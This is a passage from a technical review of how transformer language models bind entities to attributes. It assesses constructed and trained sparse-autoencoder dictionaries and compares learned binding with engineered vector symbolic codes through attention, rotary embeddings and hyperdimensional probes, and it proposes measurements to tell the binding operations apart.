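Here h is the activation, W and b are the encoder's matrix and constant, W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, u_j is the unbinding vector for the role, and f_w is the vector for the word. Each feature follows the same steps as the constructed probes, except that it compares the unbound result with a single word. ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder is an approximate inverse of all 159 detectors together.

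The dot product works as a detector only if the word vectors are distinct enough. In the example at the start of the report, green was (1, 2) and blue was (3, 1). If the square is green, unbinding it gives (1, 2), whose dot product with green is 5. If the square is blue, unbinding it gives (3, 1), whose dot product with green is also 5, so this "green square" feature would be useless.

Zhang and McCoy compared the constructed dictionaries with two kinds of trained dictionary. A top-k autoencoder is trained without labels and keeps only the k strongest features. A supervised dictionary has 159 features, each trained to match a concept chosen in advance. They measured reconstruction as the R² between the real and rebuilt activations, and quality as the probability that a feature is stronger in a random sentence that contains its concept than in one that does not, where guessing gives 50 per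 cent.

| Model | Autoencoder | Reconstruction (R²) | Quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Top-k | 0.980 | 72.5 |
| ModernBERT | Supervised | 0.968 | 99.99 |
| ModernBERT | Constructed | 0.929 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top-k | 0.971 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Constructed | 0.993 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Top-k | 0.990 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Supervised | 0.991 | 99.5 |
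| GPT-OSS-20B | Constructed | 0.985 | 99.9 |

The constructed dictionaries require no autoencoder training but do nearly as well as trained ones, with an average reconstruction score of 0.96 across six models. Zhang and McCoy conclude that tensor-product structure can explain why autoencoders succeed on these activations.

The reconstruction scores support this less strongly than they appear to. The tensor product encoder built Qwen3-8B's activations from the three words alone and reached an R² of only 0.71, while the dictionary derived from it reaches 0.99. If the two figures are comparable, the difference must come from the strengths of the features, which the autoencoder computes from the same activation it reconstructs. With 159 adjustable strengths, it can reproduce variation that the identity of the three pairs does not explain.

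The quality score hardly tests binding. Suppose a feature labelled "subject is actor" responds to "actor" anywhere in the sentence. It goes wrong only when the actor is the object, because it scores those sentences the same as ones with the actor as subject. Such ties involve only about one in 77 of the sentences without an actor as subject, so the feature's quality would still be about 99.4 per cent. A dictionary that recorded every word but no roles could therefore match or beat several of the scores in the table, though not the highest, since 99.99 per cent leaves almost no room for ties. For the other scores, a better test would compare only sentences with the same two nouns in opposite roles, where a feature that ignored roles would score 50 per cent. The constructed probes are more convincing evidence that the encoder captures roles, because they had to identify the subject and the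 object separately.

Neither score measures sparsity. The formula for a constructed feature does not force it to zero when another word fills the role, and the trained top-k dictionaries are not very sparse either. The Qwen3-8B dictionary keeps 64 features active for sentences in which only three words vary, and the GPT-OSS-20B dictionary keeps 128.

The larger gap is that Zhang and McCoy knew the concepts beforehand. Every sentence has the same form, and they gave the 159 pairs to both the encoder and the supervised autoencoder. They labelled each of the top-k features afterwards with whichever of the 159 concepts fitted it best, and the average over features does not show whether every concept has its own feature. The experiment therefore shows that a dictionary of role-filler pairs can describe these vectors, but not whether an autoencoder would discover such pairs in ordinary text, where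 nobody has listed the roles and many pairs are rare.

Still, the construction gives known factors for its features, which a trained dictionary does not. Its 154 noun features come from 77 word vectors and two role vectors, so "subject is actor" and "object is actor" share a factor. Wattenberg and Viégas had called for a method of factoring features this way, and the Othello probe that Lee and colleagues trained factors its directions similarly. For both the construction and the probe, the researchers knew the factors in advance, and the factors may be partly a convenient way to describe the features.

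### Lists at separate tokens

This objection applies in full where one vector holds several entity-attribute pairs, as at the full stop of a sentence, in an image model's summary token, or at a token with slots for two characters. It matters less where each token's vector holds only one pair. Researchers usually apply an autoencoder to one token at a time, so in "The square is green, the circle is blue", the list of features at "green" never mixes with the list at "blue".

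Separate lists avoid the confusion but do not state the pairing either. The model connects the tokens through attention, and a list of features for each token leaves that step out. One can add it by expanding the attention score. If the activation at the current token is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the activation at an earlier token is a sum of directions dⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then

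```
score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ)
```

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. The formula leaves out constants, scaling and position embeddings. Each term belongs to a pair of features at two different tokens. For a question about the circle, the term for "second pair" at the last token and "second pair" at "blue" might be 4, while the term for "second pair" and "first pair" is 0. That one interaction would explain why the head copies "blue" instead of "green".

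Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add these interactions to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to a model's output. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns similar interactions into rules. In each rule, one feature at an earlier position and another at a later one together make some output feature more or less likely.

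These methods restore the relation, but the number of possible interactions again grows with the square of the number of features. Forty features have 1,600 possible interactions in each head, and a dictionary of 49,152 has about 2.4 billion. The approach is practical only if a few interactions account for most of the score. If the dictionary has no feature for the tag, the list of interactions will also omit the match that drives attention, because that match lies in the autoencoder's error.

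*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks directly for small subspaces where queries and keys align, including subspaces for binding, instead of using a dictionary of sparse features. A subspace suits a continuously varying tag better than a set of on-off features does.

### Dictionaries with built-in structure

Other proposals change what the dictionary describes. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which read the activations of a whole text and predict the output of a layer. As in an ordinary autoencoder, each feature has an encoder that detects it at its source token, but it also has its own attention pattern that carries it to other tokens. One feature can represent a colour moving from one token to another, which a dictionary for single tokens would show as two unrelated events. But the transcoder forms each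 pattern by mixing the patterns of the model's existing heads, so it can describe where the colour went without explaining how the model chose the right colour.

A dictionary can also record relations between its own entries. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions a method that learns a forest of features, linked from parent to child, instead of a flat list. Such links could show that "red square" and "red circle" are both kinds of "red", which would fix one defect of conjunctive features. But the links apply to the dictionary as a whole, so they cannot record that the square is green in a particular text.

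Wattenberg and Viégas propose training a dictionary on the differences between tokens' activations. If "Bob" and "Thailand" carried the same tag vector, subtracting one activation from the other would cancel it, while subtracting the activation of "France" from that of "Bob" would leave the difference between their tags. A feature for that difference would indicate that the two words do not belong together. In practice, the cancellation would be imperfect because the binding vectors at a name and its country differ slightly.

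## How learned binding compares with engineered vector symbolic binding

The designers of a vector symbolic architecture choose its binding operation, so they know which vector holds a pair and how to recover one item in the pair from the other. In a trained transformer, researchers have to infer both. Several papers propose that transformers bind much as these engineered systems do. This claim is easiest to judge one operation at a time.

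*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) lists four operations for Plate's holographic reduced representations: binding by circular convolution, adding vectors, inverting a vector to undo a binding, and measuring similarity. The similarity measure is also used for clean-up, which matches a noisy result to a stored list. The table compares such systems with experimental findings on language models that read lists of pairs.

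| Operation | Engineered architecture | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding a pair | Multiplies the two vectors, by convolution or entry by entry | Adds matching tags to the entity and the attribute |
| Storing several pairs | Adds the products into one vector | Mostly keeps the words at separate token positions |
| Recovering a partner | Multiplies the stored vector by the inverse of the known item | Attention matches a tag or a word and copies from the position it finds |
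| Choice of codes | Usually random and nearly at right angles | Learned, with neighbouring tags easy to confuse |
| Removing noise | Clean-up against a list of known items | Softmax concentrates attention, and the output layer compares the result with every token in the vocabulary |
| Capacity | Noise grows with the number of pairs, and longer vectors hold more | Varies with the model, its training and the pair's place in the list |

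Convolution produces a vector with almost no similarity to either input. When a transformer adds a tag to the activation at "France", the result is still similar to other activations at "France", so one probe for the word can work whichever pair the word belongs to.

Convolution is also commutative, so the same operation on a single bound vector for Ann and pie returns "pie" when given "Ann" and "Ann" when given "pie". A transformer has to retrieve the two in different ways, because the vector at "Ann" cannot contain information about later words.

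Engineered and learned binding also differ in which vectors can serve as labels. In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) drew a random vector of 4,096 entries for each of 2,996 words. The cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors averaged 0, with a spread of 0.02. In such a system, almost any new random vector can serve as a label. The language models that Feng and Steinhardt tested could use new mixtures of existing tags but not random directions.

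### Why added tags need separate tokens

The difference in the first row of the table has the largest consequences. One engineered code uses vectors of 1s and −1s and binds by multiplying matching entries. Here it stores Alice with France and Bob with Thailand:

```
Alice    = ( 1,  1, −1, −1)       France   = ( 1, −1, −1, −1)
Bob      = ( 1, −1,  1, −1)       Thailand = (−1, −1,  1, −1)

Alice × France                    =  ( 1, −1,  1,  1)
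Bob × Thailand                    =  (−1,  1,  1,  1)
sum                               =  ( 0,  0,  2,  2)

Alice × Thailand + Bob × France   =  ( 0,  0, −2,  2)
```

Exchanging the countries changes the sum. To find Alice's country, we multiply the first sum by Alice's vector again, since each of its entries is its own inverse. The result, (0, 0, −2, −2), equals neither country's vector, so clean-up compares it with both and gets a dot product of 4 with France and 0 with Thailand. For the exchanged scene, the same steps give 0 with France and 4 with Thailand.

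Now suppose that a model adds tags instead. Let e₁ and e₂ be the entities, a₁ and a₂ their attributes, and b₁ and b₂ the tags. If the four activations end up in one vector, the total is

```
(e₁ + b₁) + (a₁ + b₁) + (e₂ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₂)
   =  e₁ + e₂ + a₁ + a₂ + 2b₁ + 2b₂
```

Exchanging the tags, so that a₂ carries b₁ and a₁ carries b₂, does not change the sum. The sum still contains every tag, but nothing in it connects a tag to a particular word. Using different tag vectors for entities and attributes, as Feng and Steinhardt's formula allows, would not help.

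This failure depends on adding the activations directly. If each one first goes through a nonlinear function, the total can depend on which tag goes with which word. For instance, if a is the word and b is the tag, squaring a + b gives a² + 2ab + b², and the middle term is a product of the two. Let a₁ = 1, a₂ = 3, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. The plain total for the attributes is 7 before and after the exchange, but the total of the squares changes from 4 + 25 = 29 to 16 + 9 = 25.

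A transformer can use additive tags if it keeps the tokens separate until some step multiplies, or otherwise combines, each word with its tag. The small network applied at each position could do this before attention pools the results, though the experiments on binding vectors did not test for such a step. Attention also multiplies, and this is where a transformer most resembles an engineered memory.

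### Attention as an outer-product memory

Some models use linear attention, which omits the softmax that turns scores into weights. If we ignore scaling, the output for a query q is each value v weighted by the dot product of q with its key k:

```
output  =  Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j  =  ( Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ ) q
```

The matrix in brackets is a sum of outer products, which makes it a tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles. Multiplying it by the query performs unbinding. A model with linear attention can store this one matrix, update it at each token and discard the separate keys and values.

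A further step shows what happens to additive tags. Let the activation at an attribute be x = f + b, where f stands for the word and b for the tag. The key is W_K x and the value is W_V x, so the outer product that attention stores is W_V (x xᵀ) W_Kᵀ, and

```
x xᵀ  =  f fᵀ + f bᵀ + b fᵀ + b bᵀ
```

The term f bᵀ is the tensor product of the word and its tag. If W_V keeps only the word and W_K keeps only the tag, only this term remains. For the text about Alice and Bob, the memory then contains France ⊗ tag 0 + Thailand ⊗ tag 1, and swapping the two countries changes the memory. A query made from the tag at "Alice" retrieves "France". The word and tag are added at each token but multiplied inside attention, because attention uses the token's vector twice, once for the key and once for the value.

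This memory has a fixed size and capacity. Exact recovery needs linearly independent keys, so a head with 128-dimensional keys can exactly recover at most 128 pairs. When keys overlap, the output mixes their values. If the right key scores 2 and a wrong one scores 1, the wrong value gets half the weight of the right one, and multiplying the query vector by five doesn't change that ratio.

Softmax attention, which most of the models in these experiments use, selects between overlapping keys instead of only reading out their mixture. It converts scores of 2 and 1 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the query vector is five times as long, the scores become 10 and 5, and the weights become about 0.993 and 0.007.

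One can still describe softmax attention, before the division that makes the weights sum to one, as an outer-product memory. The exponential of q · k equals a dot product between two infinitely long vectors, one computed from q and one from k. Any number of distinct keys are linearly independent in this form. But no model builds this memory, and a standard transformer instead keeps every key and value in a list that grows with the text, so it doesn't have to recover a value from a compressed sum.

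The output of attention also lacks part of the pair, because it is a weighted sum of values without the keys that selected them. If a head copies "France" to the end of the text, the residual stream there gains the country but no record of the tag or person that led to it, unless the value contained that too. This matters for Dhayalkar's reading of the residual stream as a sum of many bound pairs. The pairs of keys and values exist inside each attention head, and the residual stream mostly adds up what the heads retrieved. For it to hold several bindings at one position, training has to produce something extra, such as a separate slot for each entity.

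### Rotary encoding as phase binding

The rotations that rotary position embeddings apply to queries and keys also resemble engineered binding. They act on one pair of numbers at a time, with an angle proportional to the token's position. If we write a pair as one complex number z, the rotation is a multiplication:

```
z at position p   →   z · e^(ipθ)
```

Each pair of numbers has its own θ. With θ at 30 degrees, position 4 means a rotation of 120 degrees.

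Some engineered codes use vectors whose entries are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so each entry is defined by its phase. Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry binds them by adding their phases, and multiplying the result by a vector with the opposite phases of one recovers the other. Circular convolution is the same operation in another form, because a Fourier transform turns it into entry-by-entry multiplication of complex numbers.

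*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* labels slots by repeatedly binding a vector called ONE to itself, so slot 4 is four copies of ONE bound together. A rotary embedding likewise encodes position 4 by applying the one-step rotation four times. Dhayalkar compares rotary embeddings with permutations, which engineered systems use to encode order. The comparison holds for permutations that shift every entry along by one place, because such a shift multiplies the vector's Fourier components by phases.

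But the two operations have different purposes. An engineered system stores the product and later unbinds it to recover the item. A transformer rotates queries and keys only to compute a score, and the rotations partly cancel in the dot product, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. Standard rotary embeddings don't rotate the values, so the content that attention copies is not bound to any position. Rotary encoding binds a key to a place in the text, but the pairings survived when Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotations, so the link between Alice and France must come from something else.

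### What a transformer has before training

Some of these resemblances hold for any transformer, including one with random weights. Its layers add their outputs to the residual stream, its attention heads weight values by the match between queries and keys, and its output layer compares a vector with every token in the vocabulary. A transformer with rotary embeddings also multiplies queries and keys by phases. The identities above follow from the equations, so no experiment on a trained model could confirm or refute them.

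They also explain little about why one model binds well and another does not. In Li and Webb's experiments, this difference depended on the training vocabulary.

The trained weights determine whether a model gives paired words matching tags, and whether any head's keys carry the tag while its values carry the word. The evidence for tags is strong in short lists, but the evidence that heads match them is more limited and comes mostly from Oh and Demberg's experiments on Gemma-2 9B.

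Trained models also fail differently from engineered memories. Suppose an engineered memory adds together K pairs of random vectors of length D, with each pair bound entry by entry. After unbinding, the right partner has a dot product of D with the result, and the other K − 1 pairs add noise with a typical size of √((K − 1)D). For D = 4,096, the signal is 4,096 and the noise is about 256 with 17 pairs and 512 with 65. With 65 pairs, the signal is still eight times the noise, but many small language models have already failed at that load. The comparison is rough because a residual stream carries much besides the list, but it suggests that the noise of an ideal random code is not what limits these models.

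The errors also follow a different pattern. In a random code, all the stored pairs interfere about equally, regardless of their order. When language models make errors, they tend to choose a neighbouring group, which suggests that their learned tags overlap.

### An interpretation and a construction

Dhayalkar's *Attention as Binding* describes queries as role cues, keys as stored roles and values as fillers, and proposes that reasoning becomes brittle when attention departs from a proper vector symbolic algebra. It argues that attention should come closest to such an algebra when keys are nearly at right angles, few positions receive attention, and normalisation keeps the vectors' geometry consistent. On this account, swapped variables would be a sign of poor separation between roles and fillers, and contradictory answers would be a sign of interference between stored pairs.

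The paper neither proves nor tests this, and it leaves open whether the conditions it names would make attention a well-defined binding operation. Some of its diagnoses may also be wrong for particular tasks. In Gong's N-back tests, for example, diffuse attention seldom explained the errors.

Dhayalkar proposes three ways to measure how closely a model follows the algebra: how well a role cue recovers its filler, how quickly recovery worsens as more pairs share a vector, and how well a known binding operation predicts what a head does. The last is the most specific to engineered binding, because a separate direction for each pair could also give good recovery, and almost any code suffers some interference.

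Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, take the opposite approach and build a transformer by hand. In their test task, the network sees one example of a pattern and must produce another. A prompt might show "the program was translated by a compiler" rewritten as "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then supply a new passive sentence. The symbols can also be meaningless strings, so that the network cannot rely on word meanings.

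The network follows a program of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. One rule makes every position find the position before it and record the symbol there. A compiler converts each rule into the weights of one attention layer:

1. The query states which values the rule is looking for, such as a position number.
2. Each key states the values that its own token has.
3. If they match exactly, the layer copies the specified values into the token that made the query, replacing what was there.

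Each token's vector has a register for every variable, such as the token's symbol, position or region of the prompt. Smolensky and colleagues show that this layout is a tensor product representation, with variables as roles and their current values as fillers. They also prove that programs that use this layout can compute anything a Turing machine can, if the network can repeat its layers until the computation finishes.

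The construction shows that attention can carry out explicit rules on bound variables. Smolensky and colleagues stress that it concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn. Unlike ordinary language models, the network has one head per layer, makes all-or-nothing matches and lacks the small networks between attention layers. Its program for the pattern task needs 29 layers. Transformers trained on the same task need many fewer, so they cannot be using one layer for each rule.

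Smolensky and colleagues compare the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found with the region labels in their own network. In that reading, the token "Alice" holds

```
Alice ⊗ word  +  1 ⊗ region
```

and "France" holds France ⊗ word + 1 ⊗ region. This makes an additive tag part of a tensor product, which may seem to contradict the difference between adding and multiplying. But the products bind a value to a variable within one token. They do not bind Alice to France. If we add up all the tokens, the terms for "word" and "region" are the same whichever country belongs to Alice, just as the roles "colour" and "shape" failed to separate two scenes. The link still depends on attention comparing the region labels of separate tokens.

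### Mapping activations into an engineered code

Bronzini and colleagues did take measurements on trained language models. They gave six of them analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :" and trained a neural network to convert the activations into an engineered code. The target for this prompt was

```
sign( Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso )
```

in which each word has its random vector of 1s and −1s, and the sign function turns the sum back into 1s and −1s. Multiplying the network's output by the vector for Mexico should then give a noisy version of the vector for peso.

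For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the target and matched 94 per cent of its entries. The baseline for comparison is a network that always outputs −1. Adding two bound pairs cancels about half of the entries to 0. If the sign step turns these zeros into −1, three quarters of the target's entries are −1, and the baseline would match 75 per cent of the entries with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Bronzini and colleagues report that a control with shuffled activations collapsed towards a constant negative value and reached a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The probe scored well above that, so it extracts some information from the activations.

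Bronzini and colleagues then tested the probe on the same analogies in a different wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Across the six models, it recovered the missing word in 83 per cent of cases, usually together with the word it was paired with. It recovered the missing word in most cases even for Llama 4 Scout, whose own first choice was right only 8 per cent of the time. They conclude that the engineered code can faithfully capture features in the models' activations.

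This does not show that the models bind Mexico to peso by multiplication. The experimenters built the products into the probe's training targets, so unbinding works on the probe's output because the probe learned to produce vectors that can be unbound. The probe has three layers and at least 55 million parameters, so it can do the multiplication itself. If an activation held "Mexico" and "peso" in two separate slots, or as a plain sum, the probe could identify both words and output the vector for their product.

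The probe may not need to find "peso" in the activation. The prompt doesn't contain that word, but the training targets do, and the test used the same pairs, so a probe that had memorised the answer would need only "Mexico" and "currency". Bronzini and colleagues point out that some words belong to several relations (Australia goes with Canberra in one and English in another), which makes simple memorising harder. The probe also found no concepts in about 90 per cent of arithmetic analogies, so it doesn't return a stored pair for every prompt. Still, neither observation rules out memorised pairs for countries and currencies. Testing the probe on pairs absent from its training would address this directly.

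Another difficulty is that the language model never computes the probe's input, so no layer could read a bound pair from it in that form. Bronzini and colleagues create this input by taking the last token's vectors from the second half of the layers, grouping them into five clusters and adding the clusters' averages.

Their second experiment, on questions about short passages, uses targets that are sums of word codes without any products, so it doesn't involve binding. It can show which concepts the probe detects before and after the model answers, but not how they are paired.

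Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that a one-way mapping prevents causal tests, and they describe separate steering experiments with a two-way mapping. Steering would show that editing the engineered code can alter the output, but not that the model stores products, because the two-way mapping could translate the edited code back into slots or a sum.

### Measurements that would identify the operation

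A direct test for multiplication needs no probe. Take the activation at a country's token for two countries, France and Thailand, and two tags, 0 and 1, with everything else in the text kept the same. Then calculate

```
h(France, 0) − h(Thailand, 0) − h(France, 1) + h(Thailand, 1)
```

If the activation is the sum of a word vector and a tag vector, the terms cancel to zero. If it is a tensor product, the result is (France − Thailand) ⊗ (tag 0 − tag 1). This would isolate the part that Feng and Steinhardt could not detect with averages. The result should be compared with the ordinary variation between texts, because real activations will not cancel perfectly.

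A nonzero result would rule out pure addition, but it would also occur if each word-tag pair had its own unrelated direction. Replacing the large probe with a linear map to the engineered code, and testing it on pairs left out of its training, could distinguish that case from structured binding. A linear map cannot multiply two features that the activation only adds, and it could not predict the code for a new pair if each pair's direction were unrelated to the others. Success on new pairs would therefore indicate that the activation already contains products with a shared structure.

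To test whether the model uses the product, an experimenter could remove only the part of the activation that depends on word and tag together, leave the additive part in place, and ask the model who lives where. If the answers stayed the same, the model would not need the product at that token. If they changed, but removing a random part of equal size had no effect, the answers would depend on the product. In a stricter test, the experimenter would construct the activation for a new pair from its factors and check whether the model retrieves the right partner.

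For attention, Smolensky and colleagues propose looking for subspaces in which queries and keys match across prompts. As the query's content changes, the matching key should change too, and the same rotation or reflection should relate the two each time. They also suggest looking for blocks in the weight matrices that carry out such a transformation. Finding one would link the operation to the model's own weights, which a separately trained probe cannot do.

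Even these tests might not identify which engineered operation a network resembles. Circular convolution and entry-by-entry multiplication are both linear functions of the grid of products, so the learned matrix W in the encoders of McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy can imitate either one. Telling the operations apart would require examining the noise. A full tensor product with independent roles allows exact unbinding, while a convolution of the same vectors sums many products into each number and should confuse particular pairs in ways that can be calculated in advance.
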